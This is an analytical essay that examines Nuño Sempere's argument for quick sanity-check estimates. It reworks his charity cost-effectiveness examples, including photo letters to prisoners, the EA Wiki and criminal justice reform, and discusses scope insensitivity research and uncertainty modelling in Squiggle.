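# Nuño Sempere's "Estimation for sanity checks": using quick numbers to catch large errors

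## What does the essay claim, and how does a sanity check differ from a Fermi estimate?

A sanity check is a quick calculation to find out whether a claim or a decision is clearly wrong, without trying to learn the exact answer. *Estimation for sanity checks*, a short essay by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, defends the habit of doing them. Sempere published it on his blog on 10 March 2023 and on the Effective Altruism Forum on 21 March. He then worked at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which develops methods and software for estimating uncertain quantities, and had built Metaforecast, a search tool for published forecasts. Many of the essay's examples concern charities because members of the effective altruism (EA) movement try to find, often by calculation, the ways of helping others that do the most good.

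The essay's narrow thesis is that a few minutes of arithmetic can show that a claim is badly wrong or that a decision is already settled. Sempere thinks people do too little of this to catch even the mistakes that would look obvious afterwards.

"Estimation for sanity checks" is about using rough numbers to catch large errors. Sempere says in his second sentence that he also likes Fermi estimates, but they are not his subject. A Fermi estimate, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, uses rough numbers to approximate a value. A sanity check uses them to judge whether something is badly wrong, which is often possible without knowing the value at all closely.

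### How a Fermi estimate works

A Fermi estimate approximates an unknown quantity by splitting it into factors that are easier to guess and combining them. According to *Fermi Estimate* in the EA Handbook (2022), it usually counts as a success if it is right within about an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten.

Sempere taught the method at a summer camp in August 2022. In his class notes, *Introduction to Fermi estimates*, he estimated how many person-years people lived under the Soviet Union. He guessed that the average population was between 50 million and 300 million. This is a 90% interval, meaning he thought it had a 90% chance of containing the true value. Multiplying by the 74 years he counted from 1917 to 1991 gives roughly 4 billion to 22 billion person-years. He then looked up a population graph, estimated an average of about 200 million from it, and got 14.8 billion, which is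 well inside the range.

Sempere sketches a proof that splitting a problem into several factors can improve an estimate, even though it requires more guesses. He assumes that guesses err by ratios, so that half the true value is as likely a guess as double, and that the errors in different factors are independent. On a logarithmic scale, such errors add and partly cancel, so if each of n factors has a spread of s, their product has a spread of √n × s rather than n × s. For example, if three guesses are each good to within a factor of 2 and all err in the same direction, their product can be off by a factor of 8. If the errors are independent, the corresponding figure is 2 to the power √3, or about 3.3. This is better than a direct guess good only to within a factor of 10, but worse than one good to within a factor of 3.

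Sempere draws a stronger conclusion, that the relative error shrinks towards zero as the number of factors grows. This doesn't follow, because he divides the spread by the mean of the logarithms, and that mean changes when the unit changes from metres to centimetres. The ratio therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. The argument supports the more modest rule that it helps to split a quantity when its parts are much easier to guess than the whole.

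The notes also include an estimate that missed. To estimate the membership of the Chinese Communist Party, Sempere took a billion people, guessed that 0.5% to 3% of them belonged, and got 5 million to 30 million. The true figure was 96 million or a little more, over three times the top of his range and about eight times its middle. Whether such a poor estimate is still good enough for a sanity check depends on the claim being checked. If someone had claimed that the party had 900 million members, Sempere's estimate would have been enough to expose the error, because 900 million is thirty times his upper bound. But if someone had given the true figure, a hasty checker would have called it false. A sanity check can therefore use a bad estimate, but only if the checker waits for a wide gap before objecting, and the cruder the estimate, the wider the gap has to be.

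### Three verdicts

Sempere says a quick estimate can reveal that something is clearly off, that a decision is overdetermined, or that someone is bluffing (he uses a cruder word). The figures in the examples below were invented for this report.

A claim is clearly off when it implies something nobody could believe. Suppose a newspaper reports that a town of 200,000 people throws away 5 million tonnes of food a year. That is 5,000,000 ÷ 200,000 = 25 tonnes per person a year, or about 68 kilograms a day. The reader still doesn't know how much food the town wastes, but can stop trusting the report.

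An overdetermined decision is one that comes out the same way under every plausible value of the inputs. For example, an office is considering software that costs $40 a year and saves a worker 5 to 60 minutes a week, over 48 weeks, with the worker's time worth $20 to $80 an hour. In the least favourable case, the software saves 4 hours × $20 = $80, twice its price. Finding out the true saving would take effort and wouldn't change the decision to buy it.

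Bluffing is harder to establish. If a consultant claims to have personally interviewed 30,000 customers last year, that is 120 a day over 250 working days, or one every four minutes for eight hours. Like the food-waste sum, this arithmetic on its own shows only that the number is wrong, and the consultant may have misread a spreadsheet. Concluding that the consultant is bluffing also requires evidence about the person, such as how they answer when asked where the figure came from.

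### The reasons Sempere gives

Sempere recommends sanity checks because they take little effort, are useful, and are easy to defend, but these three premises aren't equally well supported.

The claim that sanity checks are quick and easy is the simplest to accept, since a check takes a few minutes and a few web searches. Sempere adds that this ease lets people practise and build intuitions. That claim is more open to doubt, because practice teaches through feedback, and he remarks in the class notes that estimates are probably most useful where nobody can look up the answer. Intuitions trained on checkable questions would have to carry over to uncheckable ones, and he gives no evidence that they do.

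A quick check can also mislead, because it can be less accurate than the estimate it tests. In the same class, Sempere estimated how many people in the United Kingdom had covid on 20 August 2022. He guessed the infected share of the population and got 67,000 to 3.4 million. He then checked this by working back from reported deaths, using guesses about unreported deaths, the fatality rate and the length of an infection, and got 30,000 to 680,000. A reader later pointed him to the Office for National Statistics, which estimated 1.3 million from random surveys. That figure is inside his original range but nearly twice the upper end of the range from the check.

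The essay's case that sanity checks are useful rests on examples Sempere chose. He does not count the checks that misled him or were uninformative, so the examples show that quick arithmetic can help, but not how often. That depends on how common gross errors are. Sempere expects them mainly because of scope insensitivity, people's tendency to value something nearly the same even when its size changes greatly.

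The standard demonstration comes from *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992). In contingent valuation, economists survey people about what they would pay for something that isn't sold in any market. Exxon hired the researchers after the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, when it expected damage claims that relied on such surveys. One of the team later wrote that the company did not influence the choice of topics or the conduct of the work, but Exxon had an interest in results that made the method look unreliable.

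The researchers told visitors to Atlanta shopping malls about migratory waterfowl that died in uncovered ponds of waste oil. They then asked for the most their household would agree to pay each year, through higher prices, to cover the ponds with wire nets. Each respondent received one of three questionnaires at random, which differed only in the number of birds.

| Birds saved each year | Share of the flyway's birds, as respondents read it | Respondents | Mean payment | Median payment |
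|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | much less than 1% | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | less than 1% | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | about 2% | 281 | $88 | $25 |

When the number of birds rose a hundredfold, from 2,000 to 200,000, the mean amount people would pay rose only 10%, from $80 to $88. Dividing shows how odd this is, because the amount per bird fell from 4 cents to less than a twentieth of a cent. *Scope Insensitivity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, relays one explanation, which is that people picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil and base the amount on that image.

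The result is weaker than its fame suggests. The economist Richard Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, pointed out that the bird counts for the two smaller programmes were labelled "much less than 1%" and "less than 1%", so respondents who went by the labels would have seen little difference between them. A few very large answers also distorted the means. When Carson used data that left out the extremes, stated payments rose by about $8.50 for each further percentage point of birds saved, and the relation was statistically significant. He still thought that the study should probably count as evidence of insensitivity, but he disputed the idea that people are inherently insensitive. Critics knew of hardly any other tests, whereas he counted more than thirty with independent samples. Economic theory also requires only that people pay more for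 more of what they want, not that payments rise in proportion to the number of birds.

The argument continues. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked about oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway, and their baseline analysis gave an ambiguous result. Whitehead (2024) was still arguing with Desvousges and two co-authors about how to analyse such surveys.

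Sempere's argument needs only the modest reading, that people can miss a factor of a hundred. But the respondents saw the number of birds, and it hardly changed their answers. Putting a figure into a discussion may do little unless someone then multiplies or divides with it.

The remaining premise is that sanity checks are easy to defend. Sempere says they overcome most, if not all, of the stock arguments against quantification. This is true of the complaint about false precision, since a conclusion with a wide margin doesn't need precise numbers, but not of the complaint that a calculation leaves out what matters.

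Comparing a charity with a benchmark, the alternative use of the same money, requires a common unit. Health economists use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), one year of life in full health. Another unit is the statistical life, which is one expected death averted, summed over many small reductions in risk. For example, a vaccine that lowers the risk of death by 1 in 10,000 for each of 10,000 people saves one statistical life. Sempere counts a statistical life as 70 years of 365 days, or 25,550 days, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving one is worth about two and a half days. These are quality-adjusted days only if the person spends them in full health. The arithmetic is simple, but it doesn't show whether a photograph that a child sends to a parent in prison, one of his examples, should be measured on that scale. If the unit misses most of an activity's value, even a wide margin in that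 unit is weak evidence about how the activity compares with the benchmark.

### The motte and the programme behind it

Sempere values this position partly because it is easy to defend. He writes that he believes it, but that it is also "a really nice motte to retreat" to when he is tired or does not want to alienate someone by arguing for more ambitious estimation. The term comes from the philosopher Nicholas Shackel, and the blogger Scott Alexander helped to popularise it, as he recalls in *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014). In a medieval castle, the bailey was the pleasant enclosed land where people wanted to live, and the motte was the cramped tower they retreated to when attacked. By analogy, someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold one once the critic has left.

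Sempere made the bold claim in *Five steps for quantifying speculative interventions* (2022), where he proposed evaluating projects with very uncertain effects to something like the standard of GiveWell. GiveWell is a charity evaluator that spent about $8.5 million in 2020 to direct hundreds of millions in donations. Evaluators would measure each type of project in its own narrow unit, convert those units into general ones such as QALYs, and eventually produce such evaluations in bulk, perhaps with software. Sempere concedes that uncertainty grows with every conversion.

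Sempere can honestly hold both views, and he says openly which is which, but the success of the modest claim shouldn't count as support for the programme. Quick checks work where the gap between a claim and the truth, or between two options, is far larger than the error in the arithmetic. Once they have ruled out the absurd claims and settled the obvious choices, the remaining questions are those where the gap is small or the uncertainty enormous. An elaborate model has to prove useful on those questions.

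The programme of careful estimation rests on Sempere's premise that the calculations need not be perfect, only better than whatever non-quantitative method people would otherwise use. One should add that the improvement must be large enough to justify the work. He argues that two estimates can each span many orders of magnitude and still leave it clear which option is the better bet. From his experience of forecasting, he expects that for most pairs of projects a well-informed person would end up 70% to 85% confident about which is better, rather than near 50%. He calls this an intuition, but if it is right, careful estimation can still reveal a good deal after the quick checks are done.

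Sempere's later remarks on the effort involved are less encouraging. In *Some estimation work in the horizon*, he reports that estimating a project's value all the way to QALYs or a similar final unit is "generally too effortful", and that the alternative the institute had tried, judging projects only relative to one another, is still unwieldy. He hopes to reduce the effort by building estimates from reusable parts. A comparison of funding decisions made with and without such estimates would settle the matter, but *Five steps* does not contain one.

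## What do the essay's examples show when the arithmetic is redone?

Most of the essay's examples consist of a single division, which Sempere mostly does correctly. The figure he compares the result with is usually the weaker part, because a different comparison can reverse the conclusion.

### A photo or twelve days of life

The Photo Patch Foundation runs a free website and app that children use to send letters and pictures to parents in prison. Its founder, Antoine Patton, taught himself to code while serving almost eight years. He told Saxon (2019), in *Meet the Formerly Incarcerated Dad Who Created an App to Connect Families*, that a Christmas card from his daughter once reached him a couple of days before Valentine's Day. Good Ventures' *Photo Patch Foundation* records a $10,000 grant in October 2018, recommended by Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient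 Giving. Good Ventures lists a second $10,000 grant in April 2019.

Sempere puts the charity's costs at $2.50 a photo and asks what else the money could do. His benchmark is the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys insecticide-treated bed nets. His figures imply that nets save a life for about $5,000:

- $2.50 ÷ $5,000 = 0.0005, or 0.05% of a statistical life
- 0.0005 × 25,550 days = 12.8 days

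Sempere rounds the result down to 12 days and calls it a pretty bad trade. At the same rates, one $10,000 grant could pay to send 4,000 photos or save two lives.

Other figures for nets change the answer only a little. GiveWell used an average of $5,500 per life saved for 2021, and its *Our Top Charities* gives the same average for 2022 to 2024. GiveWell (2026) estimated $3,700 for a campaign in Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo where malaria kills an unusually large share of young children. The most recent figure comes from GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026). GiveWell expects a $276 million grant for nets across the same country to avert 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100.

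| Estimate for nets | Cost per life saved | What $2.50 buys |
|---|---|---|
| Sempere's essay | $5,000 | 12.8 days |
| GiveWell, averages for 2021 and for 2022–2024 | $5,500 | 11.6 days |
| GiveWell, Ituri campaign | $3,700 | 17.3 days |
| GiveWell, national campaign approved in May 2026 | $4,100 | 15.5 days |

Sempere's assumption that each saved life adds 70 years matters more. In his earlier *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy's Bet On Criminal Justice Reform* (2022), he assumed that a life saved by nets lasts another 30 to 70 years, each worth 0.2 to 1 QALY, and got a cost of $90 to $800 per QALY. At those prices, $2.50 buys between 1 and 10 days of full health, so the essay's figure of 12 days is above that range.

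The price of a photo is even less certain. In the 2022 review, $2.50 was the price of a letter. According to Photo Patch Foundation's fundraising page, *50k Towards A 2.7 Million Cause*, $5 lets one child send a letter and 30 photos. That is at most 17 cents a photo, or about 20 hours of life at $5,000 per life. But the parent receives the whole envelope, which costs $5, or 25.6 days at the same rate. Choosing the photo or the envelope as the unit changes the answer thirtyfold, far more than any choice in the table.

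Sempere also says that $2.50 buys a bit more than one net. That is right for the net alone, since the 2026 grant sets aside about $180 million for 80 million nets, or $2.25 each. But GiveWell estimates that buying and distributing one additional net costs about $6, so $2.50 covers less than half of that cost.

His other comparison is deworming, which the 2022 review priced at $0.35 to $0.97 a treatment, so $2.50 would buy between two and seven treatments. Evidence Action, whose Deworm the World programme supports such treatment, reports an average cost below 50 cents, which would make it at least five. But the benefit of each treatment is uncertain. Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs* reports that GiveWell took deworming off its list of top charities because of this uncertainty, while still estimating that it was highly cost-effective because it is so cheap and has a small chance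 of raising incomes a lot.

A commenter called sjeffh accepted Sempere's arithmetic but disagreed with his verdict. Twelve days per photo seemed acceptable to sjeffh, given the long-term benefits of better morale for parent and child. Sempere agreed that it seemed acceptable or even good in absolute terms, but said that much better interventions exist.

This exchange is a little confused. The 12 days are what the same money would buy through nets, not an estimate of what the photo achieves. Someone who really thinks a photo is worth 12 days of healthy life thinks it is at least as good as nets, and Sempere can't accept that and also believe that nets are much better. The two can agree only if "acceptable" means that the photo is worth $2.50 by some easier standard.

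The 2022 review used an easier standard, $50,000 per QALY, when it converted savings in American prison costs into health. At that rate, $2.50 buys 26 minutes of healthy life. A photo could easily be worth that much to a family, but to be worth 12.8 days, it would have to do something like raise the quality of life of both parent and child by a tenth for 64 days.

So the verdict depends on the benchmark, and the right benchmark depends on the donor. Open Philanthropy could fund nets instead, and under its new name, Coefficient Giving, it has done so, providing $212 million of the $276 million grant (Coefficient Giving, 2026). For that funder the strict comparison is fair, and Photo Patch probably does worse than nets. A donor who has already decided to help American prisoners' families would need to compare Photo Patch with other ways of helping them rather than with nets.

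### The price of a word

Sempere's *External Evaluation of the EA Wiki* opens with the question of whether Pablo Stafforini, the lead author of this encyclopedia on the Effective Altruism Forum, was expensive per word. The project had received two grants, $17,000 and $34,200, for a total of $51,200. Stafforini had published 65,000 words on the wiki, drawn from notes of over 200,000 words. That is $0.79 per published word, or about $0.25 per word with the notes included. Sempere compared both figures with the going rates for similar work.

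| Work | Price per word |
|---|---|
| Editing | $0.05 |
| Translation | $0.10 |
| EA Wiki, including unpublished notes | $0.25 |
| Experienced freelance writers | $0.30 |
| Junior ghost-writer | $0.50 |
| EA Wiki, published words only | $0.79 |
| Senior ghost-writer | $1 or more |
| Top freelance writers | $1.50 |

The wiki passes the sanity check with either denominator. The numerator is also somewhat high, because some of the money paid for a research assistant. Stafforini's salary was only 55% of the second grant, so even if he received all of the first, his own words cost at most 55 cents each.

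The check was not hard to pass, because the rates span a factor of thirty and the wiki could have cost almost twice as much per published word and still been within that range. Sempere adds that the websites he took the rates from may have reasons to quote high or low, and that he also relied on his own experience of translating and writing.

The price per word would be the same if nobody read the wiki, but the rest of the evaluation depended largely on readership. Over a year the wiki had about 65,000 views and 1,800 hours of reading, or roughly 35 hours a week. Stafforini worked on it for 20 to 35 hours a week. Sempere counted this against the project because the readers were probably less experienced than Stafforini, and using an hour of his time to get about an hour of theirs looked like a poor trade.

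The evaluation cites 68,627 page views averaging 1 minute 17 seconds and gives the total as 1,016 hours, but multiplying the views by the average time gives about 1,470 hours. The software may time visits in a way that explains the gap. With either total, reading time is within a factor of two of working time.

Sempere concluded that the wiki had probably not yet produced enough value to justify its cost, but was worth funding for what it might become. Reaching that conclusion took him 50 to 80 hours. Dividing the cost by the number of words gave a price that was not absurdly high, so he had one less thing to investigate.

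### Counting the people affected

Campaigners for supply chain accountability press multinational companies to improve conditions for the workers who make their goods. Sempere first checks how many workers this could affect. Inditex, the Spanish company that owns Zara, had 2.2 million people in its supply chain in 2019, according to his earlier post *New Cause Proposal*. The essay gives 3 million for 2021. He takes this as a reason to look further.

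The number of people affected limits how much good a campaign can do. The total benefit is that number times the average gain per person, times the share of the gain that the campaign causes. If 3 million workers each gained the equivalent of one day of full health a year, the total gain would be about 8,200 QALYs a year, so the area is big enough to matter. But a campaign might cause almost none of that gain, and the head count doesn't account for cost.

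After a garment factory collapse in Bangladesh killed more than a thousand people, global brands and unions signed the Bangladesh Accord on Fire and Building Safety. Sempere had estimated in earlier work that the accord saved lives at $4,400 each, with a 90% interval of $2,300 to $18,000. That looks about as cost-effective as mosquito nets, but the companies pay that money, whereas a donor would fund the campaigning that gets them to spend it. If each donated dollar led companies to spend ten, the donor's cost per life would be $440, but if the unions would have won the accord anyway, the donation would have saved nobody.

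*New Cause Proposal* raises other doubts that a head count can't address. Inditex seemed unusually cooperative, more so than the Spanish retailer Mango, so its agreement with the unions might not generalise to other companies. Many organisations already worked in the area, and a new one with its own definition of responsible conduct could do harm, because companies tend to adopt the least demanding definition available.

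Sempere also uses a head count to rule out rare diseases, which he says affect too few people to pass a cost-effectiveness check. The essay originally said "neglected" diseases. A commenter, Nick Laing, pointed out that the World Health Organization's list of neglected diseases includes schistosomiasis, a parasitic infection. By his figures, it infects some 340 million people and might cause 2 million disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) a year, where one DALY is a year of healthy life lost. Sempere replied that he had been thinking of rare genetic diseases and changed the word to "rare".

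Laing's correction is right, but his figures show that a head count is a poor measure of severity. Two million DALYs shared among 340 million people is about two days of healthy life lost per person per year.

Even after the edit, Sempere's claim is too strong. Having few patients limits the total benefit, but not the benefit per dollar. Suppose a disease has 1,000 patients and a $100 treatment gives each of them a year of full health. The programme can produce only 1,000 QALYs, but at $100 each, which is within Sempere's range for nets. Rarity does raise the cost per patient when patients share a large fixed cost. A drug that costs $50 million to develop costs $50,000 per patient if 1,000 people need it, and $50 if a million do. So his rule is reasonable for research into new treatments but can fail for treatments that already exist.

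### Estimates from advocates

People who promote a cause sometimes publish estimates that make it look extremely cost-effective. Sempere thinks these may be biased upwards but still carry some information, because they show that someone trying their best could find at least one set of assumptions under which the idea looks great, a hurdle he says "isn't trivial".

A pass is weaker evidence when more bad ideas would also pass. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 proposed programmes are excellent, and that advocates can produce an impressive estimate for 98% of the excellent ones and 80% of the others. Then 196 excellent programmes and 640 others pass, so a pass raises the chance that a programme is excellent only from 20% to 23%. Of the 164 that fail, only 4, or about 2%, are excellent. Failing is strong evidence that a programme isn't excellent, because its advocate was free to choose favourable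 inputs and still couldn't produce an impressive estimate.

If only 30% of the weaker programmes could pass, a pass would raise the chance to 45%. Sempere's remark about the hurdle amounts to a guess that the true share is fairly low. He doesn't count how many weak ideas passed or failed.

A failed check can also be disputed, because an estimate that falls short is decisive only if it already includes everything in the programme's favour. Chloe Cockburn ran Open Philanthropy's work on criminal justice reform. In an interview quoted in the 2022 review, she said she could show a return of around 250 times the money spent, against about 1,000 for GiveWell. She thought the true figure was closer to 1,000 because the calculation left a lot out. One of her reasons was that keeping a jail bed empty for a year could be worth $250,000 instead of the $100,000 assumed. That change alone would multiply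 the return on jail work by 2.5, to about 625, so she would need other reasons to close the gap.

### Hot chocolate, raffles and the opera

The essay's smaller examples are mostly about Sempere's own time and money. A hot chocolate costs him less than the time he spends drinking it is worth, so he thinks its price shouldn't be the main consideration. Raffles are usually a bad deal because the organisers don't reveal how many people enter. Suppose entering one requires three forecasts that take 15 minutes in total, the forecaster values an hour at $20, and every entrant has an equal chance of a $300 prize. Entering costs $5 of time, so it is worthwhile only if there are fewer than 60 entrants. Someone who enjoys forecasting might reasonably enter anyway.

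In the comments, Vasco Grilo described three checks similar to the one on Photo Patch. He made them in 2021 as a volunteer for SoGive, a group that rates charities. He divided each charity's spending by the number of people it served, then calculated how much severe depression that amount could avert at SoGive's benchmark of £200 per year averted. The Royal Opera House spent £17 per person, which could avert 0.085 of a year of severe depression (£17 ÷ £200), or about a month.

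| Charity | Spending | Severe depression averted for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Opera House | £17 per visit or screening | 1 month |
| Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (Great Britain) | £820 per member per year | 4 years |
| British Museum Trust | at least £0.34 per visit | 15 hours |

In each case Grilo judged that the visit or membership did less good than averting that much depression, and SoGive's rating was "Not Recommended (Firm)".

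These are average costs, but a donor needs to know what an additional pound would do. The opera house might put on the same performances without it. When Sempere asked about the benchmark, Grilo said it came from a survey of 500 people representative of the United Kingdom, 13 members of the EA movement and SoGive's own team. A survey like that can measure what people think is worth paying, but not what it costs to avert a year of depression.

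An error in the benchmark would affect some of the three verdicts more than others. If averting a year of severe depression cost £2,000, ten times SoGive's figure, the £820 spent on a church member would still avert five months of it, and few people would think a year's membership worth that. The museum's 34 pence would avert an hour and a half of it, and it is much harder to be sure that a museum visit is worth less than that.

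## When is a rough number enough, and when does a Squiggle model help?

A rough number is enough when the gap between the estimate and the threshold is large compared with the error in the estimate. Suppose the two differ by a ratio r, and the error is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. If that curve has a standard deviation of s, measured in powers of ten, then

chance of a wrong verdict = Φ(−|log₁₀ r| ÷ s)

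where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose an estimate multiplies three factors, each with a 90% interval that spans a factor of ten. A 90% interval covers 3.29 standard deviations, so each factor has a standard deviation of 1 ÷ 3.29, or 0.304. If the three errors are independent, s is √3 × 0.304, or about 0.53.

| Gap between estimate and threshold | Chance of a wrong verdict |
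|---|---|
| 2 times | 28% |
| 5 times | 9% |
| 10 times | 3% |
| 100 times | less than 0.01% |

Three loose guesses can therefore settle a tenfold question, but not a twofold one.

The formula treats the threshold as known exactly and assumes the checker had no prior reason to expect the answer to fall on one side of it. The intervals also have to be well calibrated. If each interval should have spanned a factor of 100 instead of ten, the chance of error at a tenfold gap rises from 3% to 17%.

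Most importantly, the guesses must not share a bias. Someone who wants a high answer may guess high every time. If each of the three guesses is 50% too high, the product is 3.4 times too high, and a conclusion based on a tenfold gap in that direction is wrong nearly one time in five. Adding more factors with the same bias makes this worse.

### When splitting a quantity helps

In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) tested whether splitting a quantity into factors reduces the error. They recruited 280 people through the University of Oregon's student newspaper and had them estimate ten quantities from memory. Some guessed each quantity directly, while others estimated its parts. The table gives the typical ratio between the estimate and the truth, so 1 is perfect and 10 is a tenfold error.

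| Quantity | Direct guess | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|
| Area of the US in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin in inches | 1.8 | 1.4 |
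| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Bank failures in a year | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |

Splitting helped with five of the six quantities in the millions or above. MacGregor and Armstrong call this roughly a 20-fold improvement, but they subtracted one error ratio from the other to get that figure. Dividing the ratios gives a median improvement of about four times. The gains for trousers and shoes could easily be due to chance. Of the four smaller quantities, splitting helped only with the coin, and it made the error for Argentine immigrants almost ten times worse.

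MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that splitting an estimate into parts works when the whole is very uncertain, the parts are easier to guess, and the errors in the parts aren't all in the same direction. The immigration question didn't meet the second condition, since people disagreed about each part as much as about the total. Respondents also had to estimate the US population, which the typical respondent got wrong by a factor of two, but anyone doing a sanity check today can look it up.

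The participants were also overconfident. Those who split the problems expected 33% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but only 9% were. Those who guessed directly expected 39%, but only 11% were. Splitting the problems reduced overconfidence only slightly, so a careful checker should look for a wider gap than the formula gives.

### How Squiggle handles a range

Squiggle is the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute's programming language for calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. According to the *Squiggle Functions Reference*, writing "a to b" creates a lognormal distribution whose 90% interval runs from a to b. Its median is the geometric midpoint, √(a × b), so "2 to 20" has a median of 6.3, below the ordinary midpoint of 11. Squiggle can combine these ranges by drawing many random values from each. It can also multiply lognormals exactly by adding their logarithms.

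This avoids the common mistake of taking a low and a high figure for each factor, then multiplying all the low ones together and all the high ones together. Giving What We Can's *Making practical estimates in cases of large uncertainty* (2013) explains that this makes the final range too wide. If two independent factors each have a 10% chance of exceeding their upper bounds, the chance that both do is only 1%.

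A lognormal distribution doesn't suit every quantity. If the user writes "0.5 to 1" for a share of the credit, Squiggle puts 5% of the probability above 1, even though a share can't exceed 1.

### The criminal justice model

Open Philanthropy gave about $200 million to criminal justice reform in the United States between 2013 and 2021. In *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy's Bet On Criminal Justice Reform*, Sempere used Squiggle to estimate the cost per QALY of such reform. He imagined a campaign costing billions with a small chance of greatly reducing the prison population some years earlier than would otherwise happen.

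All the columns below follow from his ranges. The last shows how much of the final uncertainty comes from each input.

| Input | Sempere's range | Geometric midpoint | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in prison | 1.5 to 2.5 million | 1.94 million | 1% |
| Reduction if the campaign succeeds | 25% to 75% | 43% | 4% |
| QALYs lost per year in prison | 0.2 to 6 | 1.1 | 39% |
| Years by which reform comes sooner | 5 to 50 | 15.8 | 18% |
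| Chance of success | 1% to 10% | 3.2% | 18% |
| Share of the effect due to the money | 0.5 to 1 | 0.71 | 2% |
| Cost | $2 to $20 billion | $6.3 billion | 18% |

The upper figure of 6 QALYs means a year in prison could be five times as bad as a year of ordinary life is good.

Multiplying the first six midpoints gives about 325,000 QALYs, and $6.3 billion ÷ 325,000 is about $19,500 per QALY. Squiggle's median was about $19,000, so a pocket calculator is enough to estimate the central figure. The same method gives about $270 per QALY for malaria nets.

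Squiggle adds an estimate of the spread. Sempere's 90% interval for reform was $1,300 to $290,000, entirely above his $90 to $800 for nets. Multiplying the extremes by hand would have given $36 to $10.7 million for reform. That range contains the whole interval for nets, so the comparison would have looked undecided.

The gap formula also works for two uncertain estimates if s combines both errors. Here the midpoints are 73 times apart and the combined s is 0.77, so given Sempere's inputs, there is less than a 1% chance that reform is the cheaper option.

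The last column shows where more research would be useful. Sempere noted in his code that his range for the prison population was perhaps too wide, but narrowing it would have changed almost nothing. A better estimate of how bad a year in prison is would matter far more.

### The wrong average

Sempere originally reported that reform cost $76,000 per QALY on average. Readers of the review pointed out that this was the wrong average, and he added a correction on 22 June 2022.

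Suppose a project costs $900 and is equally likely to produce 1 QALY or 9. Its cost per QALY is then either $900 or $100, which averages to $500. But a donor who funds 100 such projects spends $90,000 and gets about 500 QALYs, or one for every $180. Averaging the cost per QALY gives the failures too much weight, because a project that achieves almost nothing has a very high cost per QALY.

Sempere replaced the mean of the ratio with the ratio of the means (average cost divided by average QALYs), which is $8,160 per QALY, but even that may not be the best figure. *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading* (2022), a post prompted partly by this error, originally recommended the ratio of the means but withdrew that advice in late 2023. It now favours averaging the effect per dollar, because donors usually give a fixed sum rather than agree to pay whatever a project ends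 up costing. For Sempere's model, that gives about $5,000 per QALY. The argument is strongest for programmes that a donor can repeat or scale, and weaker for a single national campaign that might fail if the money ran out halfway.

Reform remains much more expensive than nets on all of these figures. The mistake mattered more in a closer comparison, between a campaign to close Rikers, New York's large jail complex, and GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people. Sempere first put the average cost per QALY at $5,000 for Rikers and $900 for GiveDirectly, and called GiveDirectly much better. After the correction the averages were $837 and $690, and he called it only better. Averaging the effect per dollar instead gives about $750 and $460. On his inputs, GiveDirectly has about a 75% chance of being the cheaper of the two. With a gap this small, a model is worth building, but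 an error in it can also change the conclusion.

### What the model leaves out

The 2022 review counts only the direct effects on prisoners. Sempere says it omits the cost of keeping people in prison, what they could produce outside, crimes committed after release, and lobbying by opponents. He guesses that effects on families and communities wouldn't change the ranking, since a death from malaria also harms those around the victim.

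He considered the prison savings and the extra crime among the most serious omissions, and added them in an appendix that he describes as extremely rough. He assumed that each year of imprisonment avoided saves $14,000 to $70,000, and converted the savings to QALYs at $50,000 each. At the midpoints, the savings add 0.63 QALYs to the 1.1 gained from freedom, and the extra crime subtracts 0.06. The code also defines how many offences a released prisoner commits before being caught again (1 to 10), but never uses this number. Including it would raise the loss from crime to 0.2 QALYs. The cost per QALY falls from $19,500 to $13,000 without that number, or to $14,000 with it, and both changes are trivial compared with a 73-fold gap.

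The inputs are a more serious problem. One commenter, who had received funding from Open Philanthropy, thought that $500 million to $5 billion might have bought a 5% to 50% chance of success. Those two changes make reform 20 times cheaper, at about $970 per QALY, which is comparable with GiveDirectly but still above Sempere's range for nets. Another commenter, who worked with Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, thought that Sempere's price for systemic reform was about 10,000 times what new charities need to change a policy. Sempere replied that those charities pick policies that are unusually easy to change, whereas leniency towards prisoners is unpopular and American politics is expensive.

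His reply is reasonable, but the exchange shows that a 90% interval can mean little. Sempere gave both the cost and the chance of success a tenfold range, and informed readers disagreed with him by far more. The less than 1% chance that reform beats nets applies only if you share his inputs. The chance that a multibillion-dollar campaign will succeed is also hardly easier to guess than the campaign's overall value, so one of the conditions for useful splitting isn't met.

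Another comment was that the model treats spending and the chance of success as independent, although spending more should raise the chance of success. If the two rose and fell together exactly, the median would stay the same and the interval would shrink to about $2,200–$170,000.

A more basic objection is that the grants were meant to build a movement rather than buy QALYs directly. A commenter who had worked with the grantmaking team for about four months wrote that the field barely existed in 2015, and that by 2021 other funders had committed hundreds of millions of dollars to it. The commenter thought it was too early to judge the results reliably.

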